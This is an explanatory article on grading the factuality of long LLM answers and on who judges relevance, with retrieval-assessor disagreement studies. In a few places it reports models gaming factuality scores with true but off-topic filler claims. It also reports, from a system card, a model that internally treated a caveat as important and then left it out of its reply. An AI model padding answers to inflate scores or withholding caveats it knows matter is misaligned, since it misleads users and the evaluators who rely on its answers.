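# Who decides what counts as relevant when grading AI factuality

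## How is the factuality of a long answer graded, and where does relevance come in?

Factuality evaluation measures how much of what a large language model (LLM) writes is true. When a question has a one-word answer, a grader only needs to compare the model's word with the correct one. A biography is harder to grade because its several paragraphs contain dozens of separate statements, some right and some wrong. Since 2023, researchers have mostly split long answers into short statements, checked each one against Wikipedia or the web, and reported the share those sources support. LLMs now do nearly all of this work because people are slow and expensive.

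A true statement can still be useless to the person who asked, so a grader also has to decide which statements address the question and which facts a good answer would contain. These are decisions about relevance, and researchers who study search engines, in the field of information retrieval, have decades of experience with them. These decisions matter more now that developers use factuality scores to train models as well as to compare them.

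### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later systems follow. It grades each claim in an answer, meaning a short statement taken from the answer that can be checked on its own (papers also say "atomic fact" or "subclaim"). The researchers argued that sentences are too coarse to grade, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Paying people to check the claims in one biography cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

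The procedure has four steps. The details below come from VeriScore, a later system that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed for a wider range of questions.

1. **Extract.** An LLM goes through the answer one sentence at a time and lists the claims in it. It also sees up to three sentences before and one after, so that it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. It skips advice, fiction and opinion, which no source could confirm.
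2. **Retrieve.** The system enters each claim into Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results, each with its title, link and snippet of text.
3. **Verify.** An LLM compares the claim with those results. The claim counts as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. Everything else counts as unsupported.
4. **Score.** The system counts the supported claims and turns the count into a number for the whole answer.

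A claim labelled "unsupported" may still be true. If Google's snippets don't mention a true claim, it gets the same label as an invented one. When human annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The search results did not settle the other 42%.

The procedure is also slow. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that grading an average answer, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, took roughly 60 calls to a model or search engine and about 100 seconds.

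Three systems made this approach standard. FActScore grades biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead and covers other subjects. It also adds a step that rewrites vague claims and another that discards irrelevant ones. VeriScore, published later that year, omits both steps and extracts only claims that a source could in principle confirm or refute.

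All three systems are still used in 2026, though VeriScore is the main one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factuality and scored their long answers with VeriScore. Their biography prompts come from FActScore, and one of the five training methods uses SAFE. Companies still use the design but no longer use the names. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests on prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, the question set that accompanied SAFE, but with OpenAI's own two-step grader. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) mentions none of the three systems. It describes an LLM grader with web access and reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers that contain at least one.

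### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims extracted from an answer and S the number of supported ones. Factual precision is

P = S / T

FActScore is this number averaged over many answers, excluding those where the model declined to respond. A model can score a perfect 1 by writing one safe sentence. Min and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and left recall for later work.

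Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the answer does contain. Measuring it properly requires a list of those facts. SAFE and VeriScore avoid the list by fixing a number K, usually the median number of claims in the answers of a group of models, and treating K supported claims as complete:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

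F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

If an answer makes 10 claims and 5 are supported, its precision is 5/10 = 0.50. With K set at 20, the value Amatya and colleagues use for biographies, its recall is 5/20 = 0.25. F1@20 is then 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33.

Small differences in the definition change this score a lot. Rajendhran and colleagues, for instance, print a recall formula whose numerator counts all extracted claims instead of only the supported ones. Under that formula, the same answer has a recall of 10/20 and an F1@20 of 0.50, and its five unsupported claims raise its score.

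None of these formulas takes the user's question into account. If the model adds five filler claims to the same answer, all true and supported but irrelevant to the question, both precision and recall rise. A perfect relevance filter, a grading step that drops irrelevant claims before scoring, would undo this gain.

| Answer | S | T | P | R (K = 20) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
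| With five filler claims | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| With five filler claims, after a perfect filter | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

### Three places where relevance enters

Human annotators in the FActScore study could mark a claim "Irrelevant", and did so for 8 to 15% of the material, depending on the model. PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine to answer, had the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about.

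The way irrelevant claims were counted had a large effect on the scores. The instructions described them as claims to remove without checking, but the published figures add up only if they stay in the total. PerplexityAI's figures were 64.9% supported, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant. Dividing the supported share by the sum of all three gives its reported score of 71.5%, while leaving out the irrelevant claims would have given about 85%. An irrelevant claim therefore lowered a model's score as much as an unsupported one in the human-graded version. The automatic version has only the labels True and False, so a true but irrelevant claim counts in the model's favour.

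SAFE reintroduced a relevance check, and Song and colleagues removed it again in VeriScore. They objected to its cost and found that it discarded claims worth checking. Their evidence does not settle whether a relevance filter is a good idea. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, but Song and colleagues had run SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. They had also asked the raters which list contained less unverifiable material, and a claim can be verifiable without being relevant, such as a correct statement about immigration law in an answer to a question about something else.

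In OpenAI's grader for GPT-5, the LLM that extracts claims lists only those it classifies as relevant to the prompt. Amatya and colleagues instead added a relevance filter to VeriScore and compared the scores with and without it. For models that answer at length, precision was lower with the filter, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of fact-seeking instructions. The true drops are probably smaller, since the filter also removes some claims that human readers would keep.

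**Choosing the facts an answer should contain.** Any K supported claims will satisfy K, whatever they are about. The alternative is to measure recall against a reference fact set, a list of facts that someone must choose. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) automates this choice. Its system retrieves documents for the question, extracts facts from them with VeriScore's method and merges near-duplicates. An LLM then rates each fact from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the question and how central it is to the topic. The system rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and computes a weighted sum. With weights of one half, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for centrality scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The highest-scoring facts form the list, and recall is the share of them that the answer covers. A variant of recall gives more weight to the important facts.

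The lists are short, averaging 7 to 11 facts per question, so each choice of what to include matters. The same six models covered 30 to 44% of the listed facts on LongFact questions but only 3 to 11% on biographies. This wide gap probably reflects differences in the lists as well as in the models' performance.

One way to account for relevance is to judge the answer as a whole. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* after a problem arose while they were training a model at Meta. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained little about Wildes. The researchers therefore used an LLM judge, a model prompted to act as a grader, to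 compare each full answer with one from the original model, before factuality training, and pick the better one. The judge can catch an answer that is completely off topic. But it gives a single yes-or-no verdict on relevance and general quality together, and doesn't identify which claims were irrelevant.

### The retrieval test collection

People who build search engines faced a similar grading problem long before LLMs existed. Their standard tool is the test collection, which has a set of questions, a fixed set of documents, and relevance judgments. A relevance judgment is a decision by a person, called an assessor, on whether a document bears on a question. To test a search engine, a researcher runs the questions through it and looks up the judgments for the documents it returns. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all known relevant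 documents that the engine found. Assessors cannot read millions of documents for each question, so they usually judge a pool, which is a limited set of documents gathered from several search systems.

Claim grading closely resembles the grading of search results. In both cases a grader breaks a system's output into units, labels each unit and counts the labels. But in claim grading, precision means the share of claims that are supported, rather than the share of results that are relevant. An accurate statement on the wrong subject therefore raises the precision of an answer that already contains an unsupported claim, whereas an accurate page on the wrong subject lowers a search engine's precision.

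Documents also exist before anyone runs a search, so researchers can reuse one relevance judgment for every search engine they test on the collection. But a model produces new claims with each answer it writes, and those claims have to be labeled each time. With 20 or 30 claims per answer and thousands of answers, the labeling is almost always done by an LLM.

Retrieval researchers use a unit similar to a claim, called a nugget. Ellen Voorhees introduced it in 2003 as a fact that an assessor says an answer should contain, labeled "vital" or "okay" according to its importance. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, explain that nuggets are tied to the question, while claims come from a particular answer. Assessors draw nuggets from a pool of material, and the list stays the same whichever model answers. For the question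 of how many planets the solar system has, "there are eight planets" is a nugget before any model has replied, while "there are nine planets" becomes a claim only if some model writes it. Graders can use a list of nuggets to find what an answer left out, which claim checking misses, but they need claim checking to judge whatever else the answer contains.

Wanner and colleagues applied the nugget idea to claims by having an LLM label each claim's importance to the question. For questions with a single correct answer, the average response contained about 22 claims, of which the LLM marked about four vital and ten "less important". FActScore gives all 22 the same weight. Min and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on openly available models, keeps it.

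### From score to reward

Once a program can score an answer, a developer can train on the score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the grader gives each a number (the reward), and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A simpler method is to score a batch of answers beforehand, pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and train the model to prefer the first. Factual precision can be the whole reward, but developers often add terms for detail or relevance, as Chen and colleagues did. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses their VeriScore-based reward as a baseline for a newer method. Slow grading was long the obstacle, because training needs a great many scores. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one VeriScore reward takes 33 web searches and about 235 seconds when the steps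 run in sequence, or about 11 seconds when they run in parallel. Chen and colleagues cut the time for their own version to under five seconds per answer, which is fast enough to grade answers during training.

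## Who makes the relevance decision, and by what rule?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the most ibuprofen an adult can take in a day without a prescription. The chatbot gives the figure on the American label, 1,200 milligrams, and adds that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels in the blood. Both claims are true, but the second is very important to someone who takes lithium for bipolar disorder and unnecessary for almost everyone else. A grader has to label that claim relevant or irrelevant, usually without information about whether the user takes lithium.

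### What each possible judge knows

The person who asked the question knows the most about what they need. Only they can say whether anyone in their home takes lithium, or whether they already know about the warning. But people ask questions because they lack knowledge, so they are poor judges of whether information they didn't think to ask for is relevant. A lithium patient who has never heard of the interaction may dismiss the warning as padding. Few users would label 25 claims per answer, so developers rely on coarse signals such as a thumbs-down.

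Search researchers found a substitute for the person asking. In the traditional search tests of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, the assessor who judges the documents also writes the question. The assessor records the information need as a short title, a description, and a "narrative", a paragraph on what would and wouldn't count as relevant. Having written the question, the assessor has real authority over what it means. But the need is still invented, and one person's opinion becomes the official answer for every search engine later tested on the collection.

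A second assessor has only what the first one wrote down, and the amount varies a lot. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) compare older TREC questions, whose narratives averaged about 65 words, with those in a widely used 2019 collection, which consist only of a query of about eight words. Those queries came from Bing's search logs, so even NIST's original assessors had to guess what the searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues had eight retrieval academics judge the documents again, with two academics per query. The academics saw the original descriptions of the relevance grades but not the original verdicts, and each was asked to write a narrative of their own. A second assessor's judgments can show how much of a verdict came from the first assessor's reading of the question. They can't settle who was right, and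 Parry and colleagues treat the different sets of judgments as equally plausible.

Crowd workers are in the same position but have less training. They are cheap enough that a researcher can ask five of them to judge the same claim and see how much their answers vary. But each worker has to fill gaps in the instructions on their own, and payment per item rewards speed.

Domain experts are especially good at noticing what an answer leaves out, because they know things that neither the asker nor the crowd would think of. A pharmacist, for example, would probably want the lithium warning included. But experts cost more, and they tend to write for a typical patient, or to write the answer a colleague would respect, when the actual asker may have wanted one number.

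Benchmark authors decide indirectly, by writing a rule that other people or models apply. A published rule applies equally to every model tested, and outsiders can criticise it. However, its authors wrote it with particular questions in mind, so a rule that works for biographies may work poorly for drug doses.

An LLM judge works from the question, the answer and whatever else its prompt contains, and it is the only candidate cheap enough to label claims throughout training. Mohtadi and Mackenzie (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, point out that a fixed prompt represents only one interpretation of the task. They tested this by giving LLM judges different roles. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the roles included a single parent worried about a child's stress over exams, a sociology professor,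 and a designer of nightclub interiors, who was chosen to be remote from the subject. They also used a professional search-quality rater and an evidence checker for every query. The labels mostly stayed close to those from a standard prompt, but the judge's strictness shifted. So whoever writes the prompt has some of the authority over relevance that the model appears to have.

It matters which of these candidates decides. Mohtadi and Mackenzie cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that the type of assessor affected how effective a search engine appeared to be.

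### What "relevant" has meant

Part of the disagreement is over what "relevant" means. Under the simplest definition, topical relevance, a text is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. The lithium claim passes if the subject is ibuprofen but fails if the subject is "the maximum dose of ibuprofen". People can apply this definition without knowing anything about the asker, but someone still has to decide how broadly to define the subject.

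TREC's usual instruction is a practical version of this. Assessors imagine that they are writing a report on the topic, and they mark a document relevant if they would use anything in it, however small. The document counts even if another one has already given them the same information. This rule makes sense for judging documents one at a time, but it works less well for claims within one answer, where repetition is a fault. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore credited the same fact about a civil rights activist twice, because one copy read "a community leader" and the other "an community leader".

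William Cooper proposed a much stricter definition in 1971, called logical relevance. It begins by restating the user's need as a set of possible answers. A sentence is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which one of those answers follows, meaning that the answer no longer follows if any premise is removed. For example, the answer "the daily maximum is 1,200 milligrams" follows from "each tablet contains 200 milligrams" and "the daily maximum is six tablets" together, but from neither alone, so both are relevant. The lithium claim belongs to no such set and is irrelevant, whoever is asking. Cooper distinguished logical relevance from utility, which is broader and also covers whether information is credible, new or important to the user. His definition is precise, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a list of possible answers, and most evidence supports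 a conclusion without proving it.

Stephen Harter's *Psychological Relevance and Information Science* (1992) judges relevance by how information affects the reader, drawing on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's work on how people interpret what others say. On their account, information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. It might confirm a suspicion, overturn a belief, or combine with existing knowledge to yield a new conclusion. Suppose the asker takes no lithium but never understood why a friend's doctor told the friend to stop taking ibuprofen. The lithium claim explains the advice, so it is psychologically relevant to the asker. It would not change the beliefs of a pharmacist who has known it for years. A topical assessor would judge the claim the same way for both people.

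Usefulness to a particular person is also different, because it depends on what that person is trying to do. The asker with the puzzled friend learned something from the sentence, but it doesn't help decide how many tablets to take for the headache. For a patient on lithium, the same sentence may be the most useful one in the answer.

Tefko Saracevic surveyed this literature in 1975 and again in 2007. The later survey treats relevance as several relations: one between a query and what a system retrieves, and others between a text and a subject, what the user knows, the user's task, and the user's motives and feelings. On this view, people who disagree about the lithium claim's relevance may each be right about a different relation. Whoever writes a grading rule has to pick one of these relations, but seldom states which.

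### Rules in factuality grading

Amatya and colleagues wrote down an unusually explicit rule when they checked the relevance filter they had added to VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the claim, the sentence it came from, the neighbouring sentences, and the evidence, but not the automatic label.

A claim was relevant if it gave information the prompt asked for about its subject. For a biography, that covered any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy. A claim was irrelevant if it was mainly about something else, such as a related person, place or event; if it added detail the prompt hadn't asked for; or if it was about the answer, the task or the model. When unsure, the annotators were to choose "Irrelevant". A check of the first annotator's work found blank labels and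 labels that contradicted the rules, and that annotator revised the ones they agreed were wrong.

The annotators also had to treat each claim as true while judging its relevance. Mohtadi and Mackenzie's evidence checker had the opposite instruction, to penalise unsubstantiated content even when it was on topic. That is reasonable for ranking web pages, but in a claim grader it would hide errors, because an invented claim that the judge labelled irrelevant would drop out of the score.

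The result also depends on what graders are told to do when they are unsure whether a claim is relevant. For example, an answer might have ten claims, six of them supported, and the grader might be unsure whether two of the claims are relevant.

- If it keeps both, precision is 6/10, or 0.60.
- If it drops both and they were supported, precision is 4/8, or 0.50.
- If it drops both and they were unsupported, precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

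Marking a claim "Irrelevant" whenever its relevance is in doubt means a model gets no credit for true asides and no penalty for false ones. Amatya and colleagues had a good reason to be strict about relevance, since they were looking for filler. The LLM that did the filtering seems to have been even stricter. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

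In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, LLM judges decide relevance for the answer as a whole. The model receives a long document and a request, and must answer from the document. The judges first decide whether the answer addresses the request well enough to be eligible. An ineligible answer gets no credit, however accurate it is. The judges then check whether the document supports everything in the eligible answers. The first step is good at catching short, evasive replies, which could otherwise do well because they are easy to support. It does much less about answers that say too much, since an eligible answer can include any number of supported sentences on related topics.

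In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians decide what matters in a reply, and how much, before the model writes it. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write the criteria for grading the replies. Each criterion describes something a good reply should include or avoid and carries between −10 and +10 points. An LLM decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. Unlike a relevance filter, the rubric can penalise an omission. But a reply earns nothing for content the physicians didn't anticipate, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion.

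A fourth rule, used in a training reward, almost directly contradicts the first. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge rated the "information density" of long answers. An answer that sufficiently covered the question "with no extra details" lost 0.2, the full penalty. One with some additional relevant information lost 0.1, and a "rich and comprehensive" answer lost nothing. If every claim is supported and the formatting is sound, the plain answer earns 0.8 and the rich one 1.0. Amatya and colleagues would have their annotators mark unrequested detail as irrelevant, while Wang and colleagues reward the model for adding it, as long as the judge finds it relevant. Adding detail is still risky, because a single unsupported claim removes the whole point for accuracy.

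### Background, warnings and corrections

The rules come apart most clearly on things the user didn't ask for but might need. Consider three claims about ibuprofen. The first two are additions to the answer about the maximum dose: that ibuprofen belongs to a class of drugs called NSAIDs, and that it can raise lithium levels. The third is "Ibuprofen does not cure flu", in reply to the question "How many days of ibuprofen does it take to cure flu?" A literal application of each rule gives roughly these verdicts:

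| Rule | Background (NSAIDs) | Warning (lithium) | Correction (flu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's imagined report | Probably relevant | Probably relevant | Probably relevant |
| Amatya and colleagues | Irrelevant, as unrequested detail | Irrelevant, as unrequested detail | Doubtful, so irrelevant |
| FACTS Grounding | Acceptable if the document supports it | Acceptable if the document supports it | Acceptable if supported and if the judges accept it as a response |
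| HealthBench | Counts if a criterion covers it | Counts if a criterion covers it | Counts if a criterion covers it |
| Wang and colleagues | Reduces the penalty if judged relevant | Reduces the penalty if judged relevant | Depends on whether the judge thinks it answers the question |

Background is hard to judge one claim at a time. When asked for a biography of the artist Kubota Beisen, one of the models that Amatya and colleagues trained wrote that it wasn't familiar with the name, then described Japanese art of the Edo and Meiji periods. Those claims are filler, and the rule rightly removes them. But the rule would also remove a sentence about Meiji painting from a biography that described Kubota's own work, where it could be useful. A judge that reads the whole answer is better placed to tell whether such a sentence is background or a substitute for an answer.

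Warnings are hard to grade because their value depends on facts about the asker. A strict rule removes the lithium warning for everyone, including the few people it could protect, while a lenient rule lets a model attach a dozen true warnings to every medical question and get credit for each. Relying on experts is one solution, because a physician can judge which risks are common or serious enough to mention to a stranger. But this judgment concerns probability and harm as much as relevance, and it is hard to put into a general instruction.

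Several rules don't clearly count the correction of a false premise as relevant. No true claim can give the number of days in which ibuprofen cures flu, so a literal-minded annotator could conclude that nothing true is "information that the prompt asks for". If the model phrases its correction as a comment on the question ("this assumes that ibuprofen cures flu"), it also looks like a statement about the task, which Amatya and colleagues exclude. They assign zero precision to an answer with no claims, so a model that replied with only the correction could score zero once the filter had removed it. The correction also seems irrelevant under Cooper's definition, since it supports none of the answers the asker had in mind. Under Harter's definition, however, a sentence that overturns the belief behind the question is about as relevant as a sentence can be.

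### What the laboratories count

The developers of the leading models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The cards show that the developers have changed their minds about which errors matter.

In 2025, OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 kept only claims relevant to the prompt. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares GPT-5 with older models on the share of claims that were incorrect, the share of responses with at least one "major" incorrect claim, and the number of correct claims per response. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained a major error. For GPT-5's reasoning version, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The word "major" implies that someone or something had sorted the errors by importance. The number of correct claims, which helps show whether a model makes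 fewer errors just by saying less, fell slightly from 7.7 per response for o3 to 7.2 for GPT-5's reasoning version.

By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting only its two overall error rates, one by claim and one by response. It did not report major errors separately or count correct claims. Under those measures, a wrong date in an aside counts the same as a wrong dose. Importance now affects the results through the choice of prompts. OpenAI selected one set to represent conversations heavy in facts and another from difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where mistakes have serious consequences. Users indirectly selected a third set by flagging errors in conversations with an earlier model.

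OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) goes further in this direction. Its section on hallucinations uses only conversations that users had flagged, and it measures both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported. The second measure comes closest to letting the user decide which claim mattered. But users flag only the errors they notice, so a convincing falsehood about an unfamiliar subject may never enter the test set.

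For health questions, OpenAI relies on the HealthBench rubrics and corrects for their bias towards long answers. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, replies of 2,000 characters get no adjustment, and every further 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This discourages padding without requiring anyone to label it, but it penalizes a necessary warning as much as a pleasantry of the same length.

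Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by asking questions with short answers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. Whoever wrote the questions chose which facts to test, so no one needs to decide which parts of a reply are relevant. The score therefore doesn't measure what a model adds to or leaves out of a long answer. Anthropic has tested false premises separately from factual questions, which at least avoids grading corrections and ordinary answers by the same rule.

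The September card also reports on omissions in Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models put the model under test through about 4,100 investigations. One of the scores is for "important omissions", defined as failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. There is usually no real user to ask, so the audit has to supply the user's priorities. Because of the word "clearly", a fact of doubtful importance is treated as unimportant, as it is under Amatya and colleagues' rule. In the audit this helps the model, which isn't penalized for leaving the fact out, whereas under their rule the model loses credit for including it.

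The same card describes a case in which the model itself seems to have made the relevance decision. Anthropic's researchers took conversations that their monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, and used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into text. In one pattern they found, the model internally treated a caveat as important and then left it out of its response.

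## How much do human assessors disagree, and does it change which system wins?

Two careful people who apply the same relevance rule to the same documents will still disagree about many of them. Search researchers discovered this in the 1950s and have measured it many times since. They also found that the disagreement usually has little effect on which search engine comes out best. People who compare AI models on factuality benchmarks would like the same to be true of claims, so it helps to know why it holds for documents and when it fails.

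### Three measures of agreement

A plain percentage makes assessors look more consistent than they are, because most documents in a pool are obviously irrelevant and almost anyone would reject them. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) gives estimates for TREC-4, the 1995 round of the TREC search tests, that show the problem. For every 1,000 documents in the pool, two assessors would have given these labels:

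| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: relevant | 42 | 40 | 82 |
| First assessor: irrelevant | 48 | 870 | 918 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The two assessors agree on 912 documents, or 91%. But they both reject 870 of those, and they agree on fewer than half of the documents that either of them accepts.

**Overlap** ignores the shared rejections. It is the number of documents both assessors call relevant divided by the number that either calls relevant:

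42 / (42 + 40 + 48) = 0.32

**Cohen's kappa** keeps the rejections but subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If each assessor handed out labels at random, at the rates in the table, they would agree on 0.082 × 0.090 + 0.918 × 0.910 = 0.843 of the documents. Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

(0.912 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843) = 0.44

**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, 33 search engines form 528 pairs. If a new set of judgments reverses 16 of them, tau is (512 − 16) / 528, or 0.94.

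### Judging the same documents twice

*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes the first attempt to test retrieval systems against each other, which ended because the two sides could not agree on which documents were relevant. Two organisations with rival indexing methods each searched 15,000 documents for 98 requests. One judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, but they had mostly chosen different ones. After each side reconsidered the other's choices, they still agreed on only 30.9%. Later researchers avoided such arguments by having a single person judge each question, although a different person would have given different labels.

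In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested whether disagreement between assessors changes which system wins. Eight librarians or students wrote six questions each and judged 1,268 abstracts on library science against them. Each then judged the abstracts against six questions that someone else had written. The overlap between the two sets of judgments was 0.30. Lesk and Salton scored three retrieval methods against four sets of abstracts: those the question writer had judged relevant, those the second judge had, those both had, and those either had. The three methods finished in the same order with all four sets.

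Robert Burgin reached a similar result in 1992 with 100 questions about cystic fibrosis and four sets of judgments, from the question writers, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Averaged over all the questions, each of six ways of representing the documents performed about the same whichever group's judgments were used, but there were many noticeable differences on individual questions.

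Harter (1996) argued in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that researchers had barely studied the effects of disagreement among assessors and could no longer assume they were harmless. According to Saracevic, Harter mostly dismissed the earlier experiments because they ignored what affects real users' judgments. The experiments were also small, each comparing between three and nineteen methods.

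*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000; first presented in 1998) tested how much disagreement between assessors changes the ranking of search systems. For each TREC-4 question, two more assessors independently re-judged up to 200 documents that the question's author had called relevant and up to 200 that the author had called irrelevant. NIST used 14 assessors in all. Voorhees dropped one question because a new assessor found nothing relevant to it. Choosing one of the three opinions for each of the remaining 48 questions gives 3^48 possible answer keys (about 8 × 10^22). Voorhees ranked 33 systems using different keys and found a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings, so switching keys reversed about 3% of the pairs of systems on average. NIST reports similar results with other sets of questions, other measures, other types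 of assessor, and group opinions in place of individual ones.

In a second experiment, Voorhees used judgments from a University of Waterloo team that had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry for TREC-6. The team differed from the official assessors in background and working methods, and the overlap between their judgments was 0.33. The ranking of 74 systems was again stable. This experiment is probably the source of a second tau value attributed to Voorhees, 0.890, while the 0.938 comes from TREC-4. Parry and colleagues list the 0.890 without naming the collection, but the question lengths they give beside it fit TREC-6.

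NIST repeated the exercise on answers to questions, which are closer than whole documents to the claims in a factuality test. Three assessors judged the answers to each of 198 questions. NIST then ranked the competing systems repeatedly, each time using the judgments of one randomly chosen assessor per question. The mean tau between these rankings was 0.963. The mean tau between them and the ranking from a final key, which settled the assessors' differences, was 0.956.

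By 2025, test collections had changed enough that the old result might no longer hold. The 2019 Deep Learning collection has bare queries, short passages instead of the older collections' news articles, and four grades of relevance instead of a yes or no. Parry and colleagues gave each of its 43 questions to two of their eight academics. The academics judged every passage that the original assessors had graded above "non-relevant", plus a sample of 800 that they had graded non-relevant. Each academic made about 1,125 judgments.

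Agreement on the exact grade was poor. The overlap between the original and new assessors was 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the group of questions. When the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or irrelevant, it rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Yet the ranking of the systems hardly moved. Tau was 0.897 when the key mixed old and new judgments and 0.879 when it used only new ones. In the second case, about one pair of systems in 17 changed places.

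| Study | Questions | Systems or methods | Overlap (yes or no) | Ranking under new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 48 | 3 | 0.30 | Same order |
| Burgin | 100 | 6 | 0.40 or 0.49 | No noticeable change on average |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | 48 | 33 | 0.42 and 0.49 | Tau 0.938 |
| Voorhees, TREC-6 | 50 | 74 | 0.33 | Tau probably 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | 43 | 75, plus newer ones | 0.45 to 0.48 | Tau 0.879 to 0.897 |

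Some figures in the overlap column are uncertain or too high. Burgin has two figures because Saracevic gives 40% and Parry and colleagues give 0.49. The TREC-4 figures come from re-judged documents, which included 91% of those the first assessor had accepted but only 14% of those the first assessor had rejected. Most of the documents that only the second assessor would have accepted were therefore never re-judged. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* corrects for this, which lowers the overlaps from 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.30 and 0.35. The 2025 figures probably need a similar correction, since the academics saw nearly all of the accepted passages and few of the rejected ones.

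Parry and colleagues also define overlap differently, as common judgments divided by all judgments, which taken literally would include documents that both assessors rejected. But their yes-or-no figures for old and new assessors make sense only as the usual measure, because two people who gave the same label just 46% of the time could hardly reach a kappa of 0.31. The four-grade figures are harder to trust. In all four groups of questions, the published overlap between old and new assessors is identical to the published kappa, which is an odd coincidence for two different statistics. Agreement on exact grades was low by either measure, but it would be unwise to compare the 0.11 to 0.19 with Voorhees's figures and conclude that assessors have become less consistent.

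### Why assessors disagree

Assessors often disagree because they have different readers in mind. One query in the 2019 collection was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty speaking because of weak or poorly controlled muscles). One of the two academics imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what lies ahead. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge, who needs only the connection between the two conditions, and rejected every passage that didn't name specific types of dysarthria. The first academic's grades were spread much like those in the rest of the pool, while the second found almost nothing relevant. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.06, which means agreement was barely above chance.

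The query "is cdg airport in main paris" scored almost as badly, at 0.08, for a different reason. Both academics imagined roughly the same traveller and agreed that a perfect passage would give the distance or travel time from Charles de Gaulle airport to Paris, but they disagreed about what deserved partial credit. One wanted some detail about the journey, such as its cost, and rejected most of the passages for lacking it. The other accepted passages that only placed the airport near Paris. Most passages in the pool were borderline in this way, so a small difference in the rule changed many labels. The assessors needed a rule for borderline cases, like the one Amatya and colleagues gave their annotators. A better description of the user would not have helped much.

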